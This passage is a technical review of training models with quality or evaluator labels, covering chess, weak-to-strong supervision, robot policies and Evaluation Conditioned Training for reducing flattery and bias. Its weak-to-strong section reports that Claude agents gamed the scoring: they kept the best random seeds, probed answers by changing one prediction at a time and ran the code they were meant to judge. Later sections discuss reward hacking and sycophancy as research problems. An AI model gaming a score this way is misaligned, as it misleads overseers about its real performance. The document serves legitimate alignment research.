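Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect in text. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated writers about fictional people and places. Each writer was right about the same share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 writers who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

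Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform them all if people write more about subjects they understand, because better-informed people then write more of the text on each subject. In a second experiment, each writer had only 1% or 10% of the facts right, but the model could still reach high accuracy if there were enough writers and they mostly kept to what they knew.

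### Why the gain vanished at the highest cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. If so, averaging would help less as players improve, because they would share a larger fraction of their remaining errors.

As evidence, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in the same position, and found less variety in the datasets with higher caps. But they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame. Less variety also doesn't prove that the remaining errors are shared.

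The network may have limited how well the models played. All three models were the same size and worked only from the written record, and none clearly exceeded 1500. Training the same network on stronger players would help settle this, because if it then played well above 1500, the network would not be what held back the model with the highest cap.

The models may also have inferred a quality label from the moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a chess model that received no ratings. A simple classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 using the network's internal activity, and this estimate of skill influenced the model's next move. A model that starts a game well might therefore continue as one of the stronger players in its data would. Imitating those players wouldn't by itself take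 the model past the cap, since no player in the data is above it.

### Chess models that take a rating as input

Some chess models do receive the players' ratings, which are supervisor-quality labels. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained one such model, Allie, on 91 million Lichess games. Allie represents each rating as a point on the line between two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000.

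They then had Allie play people on Lichess. The table shows the rating at which it performed against opponents rated about 2500.

| Version of Allie | Performance |
|---|---|
| Label matches the opponent's rating, move sampled at a temperature of 1 | 2136 |
| Label of 2500, most probable move | 2260 |
| Label matches the opponent's rating, with a search through possible continuations | 2528 |

Against opponents rated about 1100, the version without search performed at 1134, close to the requested level. But at higher requested ratings, still well inside the observed range, its performance falls below the target. Playing the most probable move recovers only about a third of the shortfall at 2500. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, and a network that chooses a move in a single pass may be unable to reproduce this. If so, a label of 2800 would probably help little.

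The model in *Maia-2* (2024) has no label for play above its data, because its highest rating category includes everyone rated 2000 or more. Its successor, Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), places ratings on a line from 0 to 5000, although the strongest people reach only about 3000. A user could enter 4000, but the training games include no play at that level.

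Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied Maia-3's rating label from 700 to 2500, within its training range. As the label rose, the attention layers that most affected the score of a given move were deeper in the network. This shift slowed at higher ratings. In one series of measurements, the average depth increased by 0.11 layers between 700 and 800 but by only 0.01 between 2400 and 2500. However, depth is not a measure of playing strength.

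*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) added text prompts to a strong chess network whose original parameters stayed fixed. Its training data contained no ratings below 600. Unexpectedly, when a prompt gave a rating far below that, the model partly reverted to stronger play, which Siu and Istead think is probably the influence of the original network. A prompt with a very high rating might also bring out that network's strength, but the gain would then come from its earlier training, not from a trend in the human games.

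A low rating label can also hide ability the network still has. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders with a low label and finds the best move with a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating label.

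Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer to output the best move. For labels below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on held-out positions. The low label had therefore left most of the network's information about the position intact but changed how the network used it. But they chose positions that Maia-2 already solved with its highest label, so the experiment provides no evidence of hidden ability beyond that level.

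### Students that are more capable than their teacher

Large language models can similarly have abilities that their supervisors' examples don't show. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
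2. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to estimate the best performance the student could have reached.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (best performance − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. Any PGR above zero means the student outperformed its supervisor without a quality label.

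Here the student has only one supervisor, so the gain can't come from averaging the errors of many people. Some of it may come from averaging out the supervisor's own random errors. The rest depends on pretraining, which can make the student able to do the task before it sees any of the supervisor's answers. Those answers then mainly indicate which task to do.

The training loss works against this gain, because the student can reduce its loss by predicting the supervisor's mistakes if they follow a pattern. The 2023 experiments showed signs of this imitation. When the student was only slightly more capable than the supervisor, its performance usually rose throughout training. When the gap was larger, performance often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

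Stopping training early can preserve more of the gain. But researchers need correct answers to test the student on to find the best time to stop, and people who supervise a more capable system may not have them.

### Claude's search for better methods

In 2026, AI agents greatly improved on the existing methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

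Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, then worked on the problem in parallel. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

Several of their methods use the student's existing abilities to decide which of the supervisor's answers to trust. One with a PGR of 0.78 estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines its answer with the student's initial prediction. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A and, on examples like this, is right 70% of the time whichever response is better. If the student initially gives A a 20% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives

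0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37.

The student then trains on a label that favours B, which contradicts the supervisor. This can correct even a systematic error if the student's initial prediction is right. Another method, which achieved a PGR of 0.75, trains only on the half of examples whose labels best fit the patterns in the student's internal representations.

The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, so the score of 0.97 may be partly fitted to the test data. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes similar shortcuts and reports that the researchers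 disqualified the entries they caught.

New tasks provide a better test of the methods. The researchers adjusted the settings for each task but left the methods unchanged. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code.

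The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78. On Sonnet 4, it improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers report that the larger model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect this was because they used only a simple way of asking for them.

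### When a label could add something

The three graders from the first section, who are wrong 40%, 30% and 20% of the time, show when a quality label is unnecessary. If their mistakes are random, their verdicts on any kind of answer are right 70% of the time on average. A model that learns these frequencies without a label and always gives the more probable verdict is right every time, so asking it for an error rate of 0% could not improve it.

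A quality label could help with errors that all the supervisors make but the better ones make less often. Suppose that three graders, from worst to best, are wrong about some hard answers 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The most common verdict is wrong, both overall and for the best grader. But the error rate falls by 10 points with each better grader. If this trend continued, a grader two steps better than the best would be wrong 40% of the time, and a model that imitated this grader's most common verdict would be right.

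The plans in Evaluation Conditioned Training to label evaluators by model size rely on a trend of this kind. A pretrained student might correct the evaluators' wrong verdicts without any label, so a fair test would train two copies of one model on the same data, with labels for only one of them, and take the most probable output from each. In chess, researchers could train two copies on games by players rated below 1500, include the ratings for only one, and ask that copy to play at 2000. The copy with ratings would have to play better than the other to show that the ratings help, since averaging alone could lift either copy above 1500.

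## Language models and robot policies prompted with quality scores

A language model can take a quality label as ordinary text in its prompt, such as "write a response that scores 10", with no change to the network. Robot policies built on language models can do the same. Since 2022, researchers have trained both on labelled examples of mixed quality. When they use the trained models, they mostly request the best label in the training data, or one close to it. To get beyond that level, several researchers generate new outputs, score them and train again.

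### Quark and its moving top fifth

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used this approach to make GPT-2 write less toxic text:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each continuation.
2. A program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own label.
3. The model trains on every group, with the group's label in its input. A penalty keeps it close to the original model.
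4. The model continues the prompts again, this time with the label for the top group. The new continuations join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

The researchers then sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. With the original GPT-2, at least one of the 25 was toxic for 52% of the prompts. Training with Quark reduced this to 3.5%, and training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reduced it to 4.4%.

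Google's Perspective API produced these figures and was also the scorer used in training, so people's judgements are a useful check. Human raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO, both figures were 12%. Quark therefore improved on the original model, but its small lead over PPO may exist only in the API's scores.

In another experiment, every new sample came from the original GPT-2. The pool never improved, and requesting the top group still led to toxic text for 18% of validation prompts. When the samples came from the improving model instead, this fell to 3.5%. The label alone probably accounts for much of the drop from about 52%, and renewing the pool removed most of the remaining toxicity.

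Repeated selection can raise scores a lot without any extrapolation. Suppose the original model's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top fifth averages 1.40. If the model learns to copy that fifth exactly, the best fifth of its new outputs corresponds to the top 4% of the original ones, which average 2.15. After a third round, the model typically produces outputs as good as those the original produced once in 125 attempts, and its average score is 2.74.

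Quark moves more slowly than this because old samples stay in the pool and the penalty discourages large changes to the model. But a network can produce outputs that the original model almost never would, and the next round keeps the good ones. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell over time for all five labels, so the same top-group label produced less toxic text in later rounds.

### Scores in the training text

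Quark adds labels after pretraining, whereas Korbak and colleagues added them during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence or line and put a marker in front of it, "good" if the score reached a threshold and "bad" otherwise. A user who wants good text starts the prompt with the "good" marker.

With only two labels, "good" is the highest quality a prompt can request, and requesting it produces something like a typical passage above the threshold. Raising the threshold sets a higher standard but leaves fewer "good" examples to learn from. The labels also reduced the model's general ability somewhat, perhaps because ordinary text without them had become unfamiliar. The paper suggests that leaving some sentences unlabeled reduces this problem.

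SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses finer labels. People rate some responses on attributes such as helpfulness and humour, and a second model learns to predict these ratings. The second model then labels a larger dataset, and the language model learns to produce each response given its scores. The version in *HelpSteer* (2023) predicts nine labels on a scale from 0 to 4. A user can request any combination of scores, so a request may fall outside the convex hull of the training scores even when each individual score is common.

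*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this training does not make the model's responses match the requested scores. Its revised method samples several responses to each prompt and trains the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

P(response | scores, prompt) ∝ P(scores | response, prompt) × P(response | prompt).

The rating predictor supplies the first factor on the right, so the language model can match a request only as well as the predictor can detect a match. The original SteerLM also had an optional round of sampling and retraining, according to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024).

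*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds scores to preference training. Ordinary preference training raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. If the two responses score 9 and 8, the model learns to avoid the second even though it is nearly as good as the first. The paper's method turns each pair into two training examples with different target scores in the prompt. In this case, the first response is treated as better when the target is 9, and the second when the target is 8.

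GPT-4 scored the training responses from 1 to 10, and the prompt at inference always specifies a score of 10. That score is on the training scale, and the paper calls top-scoring responses sparse, not absent. The difficulty is therefore low coverage, as with return-conditioned agents when few recordings reached the target return, although the paper describes the method as extrapolating to better responses.

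The table shows results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. The win rates are corrected for response length.

| Training | Score requested | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | none | 20.9% |
| Ordinary preference training | none | 21.5% |
| Ordinary preference training | 10 | 24.4% |
| Preference training with scores | 6 | 25.6% |
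| Preference training with scores | 8 | 28.7% |
| Preference training with scores | 10 | 31.2% |

The model's performance rises with the prompted quality score all the way to 10. It outperforms the ordinarily trained model by 4.1 points when prompted with a score of 6 and by 9.7 points when prompted with 10, so 5.6 points of the gain depend on prompting with the higher score.

More recent work has labeled pretraining documents by source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it and removed the addresses near the end of training, so that the model would also work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to the prompt further improved performance and reduced harmful output.

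Such labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated by formal grammars, whose hidden properties the researchers knew. After short prompts, models trained with metadata were worse at inferring these properties than models trained without it. After longer prompts, they caught up and did better on downstream tasks. When a label reveals a property during training, the model probably has less need to learn to infer it from a few words.

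*Steerable by Design* (2026) conditions a model on concepts instead of quality. It extracts the training signal from each reply, then steers the trained model with signals computed from a concept's description or examples. One baseline uses a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels.

### Robots asked for good work

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, gave such a policy a quality label for each action. Their method has four steps:

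1. Robots attempt a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. An expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the task will take.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each action as positive or negative.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. At use, the input always says "positive".

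Suppose the second network predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot is then 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, and this lead is the action's advantage. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold, usually set so that about 40% of the new data qualifies. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was reliable but slow, the researchers raised the threshold until only about 10% qualified. This let them request better work while keeping the label inside the observed range.

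Training on the robots' own attempts roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry. With T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50% overall. With cardboard boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. The second network also trains on the new attempts in each round, so "positive" comes to mean better than a higher average.

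The company's next model uses more detailed labels. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled each episode with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the segments that contained mistakes. When they run the policy, they request a quality of 5, no mistakes and an episode length at the 15th percentile for the task. About 15% of the recorded episodes were at least that fast, so the policy has plenty of examples at that speed.

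This single model matched the specialised 2025 policies on their own tasks and completed more tasks per hour when folding varied laundry and building boxes. It had an advantage because its training data included the attempts those policies made while learning.

Ai and colleagues also trained eight policies to fold laundry, half with labels and half without, a comparison still missing for chess. Each half used the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the human demonstrations. Adding lower-quality data kept improving performance with labels but could worsen it without them. This is good evidence that labels help a policy separate good work from bad, as returns did for Decision Transformer, but every request was inside the observed range.

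A quality label can also have little effect on what a robot policy does. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, changed only the label and checked whether the planned movement changed in a consistent way. The label had a limited effect when it was in the prompt, perhaps because it had to pass through the language part of the network, so they fed it directly into every layer of the part that produces movements. They also trained a network to predict the label directly instead of calculating it from estimates of progress.

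Their data combined 100 clean demonstrations with 100 that contained deliberate errors and retries. The table shows success rates over 30 attempts.

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, no label | 50% | 3% |
| Label calculated as in the 2025 model, in the prompt | 50% | 27% |
| Directly predicted label, in the prompt | 70% | 40% |
| Directly predicted label, fed to the movement layers | 90% | 57% |

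With so few attempts, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 90% is about 10 points. Wang and colleagues caution that the results do not show that each change helps on its own. A label with three grades instead of two did slightly worse on the bowls, at 87%, and much worse on the key, at 33%.

### Why the grader must recognise the improvement

Each round of sampling and retraining moves the observed range toward whatever the grader scores highly. Random grading errors slow this shift. If the errors are as large as the real differences between outputs, the top fifth by score has an average true value 0.99 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 for a perfect grader. The errors are new in each round, so outputs that scored well by luck gain no lasting advantage and improvement can continue.

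A consistent bias is more dangerous because every round selects for it. When Zhang and colleagues trained one model with scores instead of ordinary preference data, its win rate rose from 41% to 66%, but its responses also became 65% longer. After correction for length, the win rate rose only from 53% to 61%. If a grader that favors longer responses scored several rounds, the responses might keep getting longer without getting much better.

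Zhang and colleagues also compared two graders. When they added a target score only for the better response in each pair, the length-corrected win rate rose from 41.8% to 44.7% with a small grader (0.4 billion parameters) and from 42.3% to 48.7% with a stronger one (8 billion). Using both responses' scores raised the result with the small grader to 48.2%, so better use of noisy scores made up for much of the difference between the graders.

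Responses can also reach the top of the grader's scale. If every response above a certain quality gets a 10, the scores no longer distinguish the better ones, and the range of scores stops rising.

Folding laundry suits this method because people can see whether a shirt is properly folded and time how long it took, so they can recognise work that is faster than their own. But when supervisors cannot check the work, retraining can reinforce their mistakes, as it would if the three graders who all misjudge the same fifth of the answers scored every round. Labels that describe the evaluator are meant for situations like this, where nobody can provide better scores.

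### Amplifying the label

Classifier-free guidance, which the design method DDOM used to exaggerate the effect of a score, can also take a robot beyond its best-labelled examples without a label outside the observed range. The 2025 robot policy trained without its label 30% of the time, so it can predict actions with or without one. With guidance, the probability of an action a in a situation s is proportional to

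π(a | s) × (π(a | s, good) / π(a | s))^β.

The ratio in brackets is how much more common the action is among good examples than among all examples. At β = 1 (γ = 0 in DDOM's formula), this is an ordinary request for good behaviour.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the probability that the action is labelled "good". As β grows, the policy therefore moves from imitating good examples towards always choosing the action with the highest such probability, however rare that action is.

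Suppose 60% of a robot's recorded movements are slow, 39% are brisk and 1% are jerky. The grader approves 15% of the slow ones, 50% of the brisk ones and 90% of the jerky ones. The approval rates for slow and brisk movements match how often they actually work, but only 20% of the jerky movements work.

| β | Slow | Brisk | Jerky | Grader approves | Movement works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 29% | 29% |
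| 1 | 31% | 66% | 3% | 41% | 38% |
| 2 | 11% | 82% | 7% | 49% | 44% |
| 5 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 63% | 40% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 86% | 23% |

Moderate guidance does better than an ordinary request because it makes brisk movements more common than they are in the good examples. Strong guidance makes the policy more likely to choose the rare action whose approval rate is wrong. The grader's approval keeps rising, so the problem could not be detected from its scores alone.

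Amin and colleagues found that a high β can push a robot's movements towards the edge of what the policy has learned, which can make them too aggressive. They relied mainly on the advantage threshold and added guidance with β between about 1.5 and 2.5 where it helped. Ai and colleagues used values from 1.3 to 2.2, which correspond to β from 2.3 to 3.2 here because their formula starts from the labelled prediction.

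### Requests above the training range

Quark, the models trained on scored preferences and the three robot policies are all prompted with quality labels from within their training scale. None of the five papers reports testing a label above that scale, and where the labels are words such as "good" and "positive", no higher label exists.

A user could prompt a model for a response that scores 11 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the grader never gives an 11, so its scores couldn't show whether the model succeeded. Researchers could instead test extrapolation by leaving responses that scored 9 or 10 out of training. The closest experiment is the one with restaurant and business reviews, where rewrites usually missed target ratings outside the training range.

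A more direct test would use episode length. Someone could ask a robot to fold a shirt faster than in any recorded episode, then time it and check the fold.

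## Evaluation Conditioned Training: asking for a better evaluator than any used in training

In Evaluation Conditioned Training (ECT), the label on each training example describes how the evaluator will judge the answer, such as how easily the evaluator gives in to flattery, instead of describing the output. The feedback on that example matches the label. After training, the user deliberately goes outside the training range by describing a better evaluator than any used in training.

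The method first appeared in a forum post, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, which originally called it Monitor Sensitive Training. In August 2026, Harris, Corra, Chaudhury and Hao released a paper, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. The paper contains a new version of the post's political bias experiment and repeats its flattery experiment with nine training runs per condition.

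### Why a description might be enough

The case for ECT has two premises. The first is that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving feedback that rewards exactly the right behaviour. A company whose graders spend two minutes on each answer can't reward qualities that only an hour of study would reveal, but it can truthfully write that the grader had two minutes. The second is that a capable model already knows enough to behave as a better judge would want. Harris and colleagues relate this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its evaluator can't tell whether it has done so.

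One objection is that descriptions will have flaws too, and that the model will learn to exploit whatever they leave out. Harris and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that ECT only has to improve on ordinary training, for instance by making early AI systems reliable enough to help with research on aligning later ones.

The first premise has some theoretical support. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that stopped in front of a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes believed it had grasped the ball and gave it credit. Someone who knows what the evaluators believed can attribute that credit to grasping the ball rather than to what the hand actually did.

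This works only if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough. Suppose an evaluator cares about two features of an answer, correctness and politeness, and gives the feedback

b₁r₁ + b₂r₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are how correct and how polite the evaluator believes the answer to be, and r₁ and r₂ are how much each feature matters to them. If the evaluator takes every polite answer for a correct one and every rude answer for a wrong one, b₁ always equals b₂. The feedback then reveals r₁ + r₂ but not r₁ alone, however much of it there is. A second evaluator who sometimes tells the two apart would settle the matter. For ECT, this suggests that training needs evaluators with different blind spots.

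### How it differs from inoculation prompting

ECT builds on inoculation prompting, a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw. As Anthropic describes it, developers change the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that request out when they use the model. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), every training response is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is removed.

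The separation can be nearly complete. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models almost always exploited a loophole in a programming task when the training prompt contained a line that pointed to it, but almost never once the researchers removed that line.

Developers who use inoculation have to know in advance which bad behaviour to request. With ECT they only need to know how they score the answers, and any trick that fools the scoring should become associated with the description of that scoring. Harris adds in a later comment that the developer never has to tell the model to misbehave. While inoculation tries to stop a bad habit from spreading, ECT has the more ambitious aim of producing behaviour better than any the feedback rewarded, by continuing the trend from weaker evaluators to stronger ones.

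The description may have to be quite detailed. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that training on realistic reward hacks (answers that get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) made models behave worse in unrelated situations. A prompt that simply told the model to "reward hack" didn't prevent this. A long prompt, adapted from the instructions that had produced the data, finally did. The post tentatively attributes the difference to the short prompt containing too little information for the model to recognise which behaviour it referred to. An ECT label such as "a small model checks the code" could be too vague in the same way.

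### The experiment on political bias

In the forum post's first experiment, researchers generated about 1,900 short news articles, each with one of four political leanings: strong left, centre left, centre right or strong right. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to write these articles. One copy received no label, the ECT copy received the article's true leaning as a description of its evaluator, and the third received one of the four descriptions at random.

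All three then wrote articles on 200 new topics, under instructions to be unbiased. For the two labelled copies, the prompt also described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the bias of each article from 0 to 10.

The ECT copy's average bias was 53.9% lower than that of the copy trained without labels, and it did better on 85% of the topics. Compared with the copy trained on random labels, its average bias was 41.8% lower, and it did better on 60.5% of the topics. This implies that the random-label copy was about 21% less biased than the one without labels, so part of the gain came from just having the word "unbiased" in a label. None of the ECT copy's articles failed a separate objectivity check, compared with 23% for the random-label copy and 27% for the copy without labels.

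Before any of this training, the Llama model passed that check 97.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on slanted articles damaged an ability the model already had, and the labels limited the damage. The researchers acknowledge this. They exaggerated the bias so that a small experiment could detect an effect, and they ask readers to imagine a developer who has only slanted articles to train on.

Whether "unbiased" counts as extrapolation depends on what the labels measure. If the four leanings are −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale from left to right, "unbiased" is 0, in the middle of the data, where leverage has its lowest possible value of 1/n. If the label instead measures the strength of the bias, training contains only strengths of 1 and 2. A request for 0 lies outside that range, and its leverage is 10/n, above the warning value of 6/n. With both scales together, the convex hull contains only strengths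 from 1 to 2 at the political centre, so the request is still outside. In reply to a reader, the researchers agreed that they were interpolating on the political spectrum and extrapolating on the strength of bias.

A model could pass this test using only the first scale, by writing an article halfway between centre-left and centre-right. That may be a good way to get balanced writing from slanted examples, but it requires evaluators who err in opposite directions. If the evaluators can all be flattered, or all miss the same kind of error, no midpoint between them avoids the flaw.

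The change of prompt might also explain some of the gain. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model can show less of a trained behaviour because its prompt differs from the training prompts, even when the wording has nothing to do with the behaviour. The ECT copy learned to associate slanted writing with four particular labels, so any unfamiliar label might have weakened the slant and let the original model's behaviour return. The random-label copy doesn't rule this out, because it had learned that the labels were unrelated to the slant. A better control would give the ECT copy a new label about something irrelevant, such as the evaluator's favourite food.

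The August paper's version provides some evidence on this. Harris and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of text from opposite political sides. When the label described a progressive evaluator, the training data had strong responses to the progressive prompts and weak responses to the conservative ones, and the reverse for a conservative evaluator. They tested the models on 1,350 new pairs from Anthropic's public test of political even-handedness.

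With the label for an unbiased evaluator, the ECT model was more even-handed than the other fine-tuned versions. The gap in hedging between the two sides, on a five-point scale, was 1.31 with ECT, 1.67 without labels and 1.69 with random labels. But the original model was again the most even-handed, at 82.0%. It also refused 8.7% of the prompts, while the ECT model refused only 0.5%. This suggests that the unfamiliar label didn't simply switch off the effects of fine-tuning, because refusals should then have returned as well.

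### The experiment on flattery

The second experiment has a numerical label, so it is easier to analyse. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether it is correct. Half of the answers are wrong. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learns by reinforcement from a reward that depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
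|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The label expresses s as a percentage of 1.5, so training covers labels from 33% to 100%. At test time, the label is 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives no credit for flattery.

Harris and colleagues compared ECT with training without labels and training with random labels. The table gives averages over nine runs, with standard deviations where available.

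| Model | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9 ± 2.3% | 51.5 ± 2.8% |
| Random labels | 47.6 ± 5.0% | 48.4 ± 5.6% |
| ECT | 21.6 ± 15.8% | 73.8 ± 19.3% |

For the original model, the two figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the first column counts wrong approvals as a share of all replies, not only of replies to wrong answers. If so, the original model approved about 95% of the wrong answers, and ECT approved about 43%.

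The training must have taught the model to use the label. The model can't have made this gain by returning to the original model's habits, because the original model regularly flattered users. The label's meaning wasn't enough either, because the forum post reports that the original model flattered users just as much when its prompt described the strictest evaluator.

The comparison with unlabelled training is less informative than it looks. The average value of s over training is 1, so approving a wrong answer earns as much on average as rejecting it. A model that can't see s earns an average of 1.0625 per problem whether it calls every answer correct or is always honest. Training without labels, or with random ones, therefore did not reward the model for flattering less.

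### What a label of 0% asks for

The reward table also determines what the model should do at each label. When the user's answer is wrong, the reward is 1 for honesty and s for flattery, so honesty is the better choice whenever s is below 1, which is the case for labels below 67%. About half of the training examples already rewarded honesty more than flattery. At a label of 0%, the model should keep doing what it should do at 33%.

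A perfect response curve would therefore be flat from just below 67% down to zero. The experiment can test whether good behaviour persists under an unfamiliar label, but it can't show that a better label produces better behaviour than any that training rewarded. The natural comparison would be a model trained without labels on only the examples where s is below 1, because honesty always earns more reward there. The forum post concedes that its political experiment is a better case for ECT than this one, for much the same reason.

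Leverage indicates how far the request is from the data. If s is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/12. For a straight line fitted to n examples,

n × leverage = 1 + 12(s − 1)²,

and the warning value is 6.

| s | Label | n × leverage | Better reply to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 4 | "correct" |
| 1.0 | 67% | 1 | equally good |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 | "incorrect" |
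| 0.35 | 24% | 6 | "incorrect" |
| 0.25 | 17% | 7.8 | "incorrect" |
| 0 | 0% | 13 | "incorrect" |

Requests with a label below about 24% go past the warning value. At 0%, the standard error of the straight line's prediction is 1.8 times as large as at the edge of the data. These figures do not predict how often the model will fail, because the correct behaviour here is a step rather than a straight line.

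In the forum post's experiment, flattery fell almost to zero as the label became stricter, then rose slightly as the label neared 0%, so 0% was not the best label to use, although it described the best evaluator. The researchers don't know why flattery rose, but suggest that the learned pattern may weaken as labels move further from the training data. The model might also be drifting back towards the original model's flattery, much as the chess model UniMaia partly reverted to stronger play when its requested rating was far below any in its data.

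In the August paper, Harris and colleagues tested each model every 50 training steps at s = 0.25, a value inside the range they had held out, and used the results to choose which saved version to keep. A real user whose strictest evaluator had s = 0.5 couldn't run that test, so the results at 0% may be somewhat better than such a user could expect.

### Getting a model to read the label

Three of the nine ECT runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to flatter. The mean and standard deviation imply that, on average, the other six still approved wrong answers in at least 10% of all replies, which is about a fifth of the wrong answers.

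The rewards help explain why a model might ignore the label. Calling every answer correct earns 1.0625 per problem, while using the label perfectly, by flattering only when s is above 1, earns 1.125. That is only 6% more, and the model has to discover it by trial and error. The researchers added a bonus for keeping both replies likely, which stops training from settling too early on one reply. According to the forum post, the experiment also depended on the learning rate, the size of the trainable part of the network and whether the label was in bold type.

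The wording mattered too. Converting s to a percentage helped, perhaps because models have seen many scales from 0 to 100%. Verbal grades such as "high" and "medium" also worked fairly well, but a few broad categories generalised worse than a fine scale. The political experiment needed little tuning, and small changes in wording didn't remove its effect. Its labels were ordinary descriptions, and the model learned from example articles, which provide much more information than a single reward.

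These results don't show whether the model follows the meaning of the words or a numerical trend. A useful test would keep the percentages but replace "suggestibility" with a meaningless name. If the model were just as honest at 0%, it would be continuing a trend in the numbers. If it weren't, the original result would depend largely on what the model already knew about the word, and results for one label would be weak evidence about another. One reader suggested replacing the labels with random identifiers. That would show whether the model can learn an association at all, but it couldn't test extrapolation, because no random identifier stands for something better than the best label in training.

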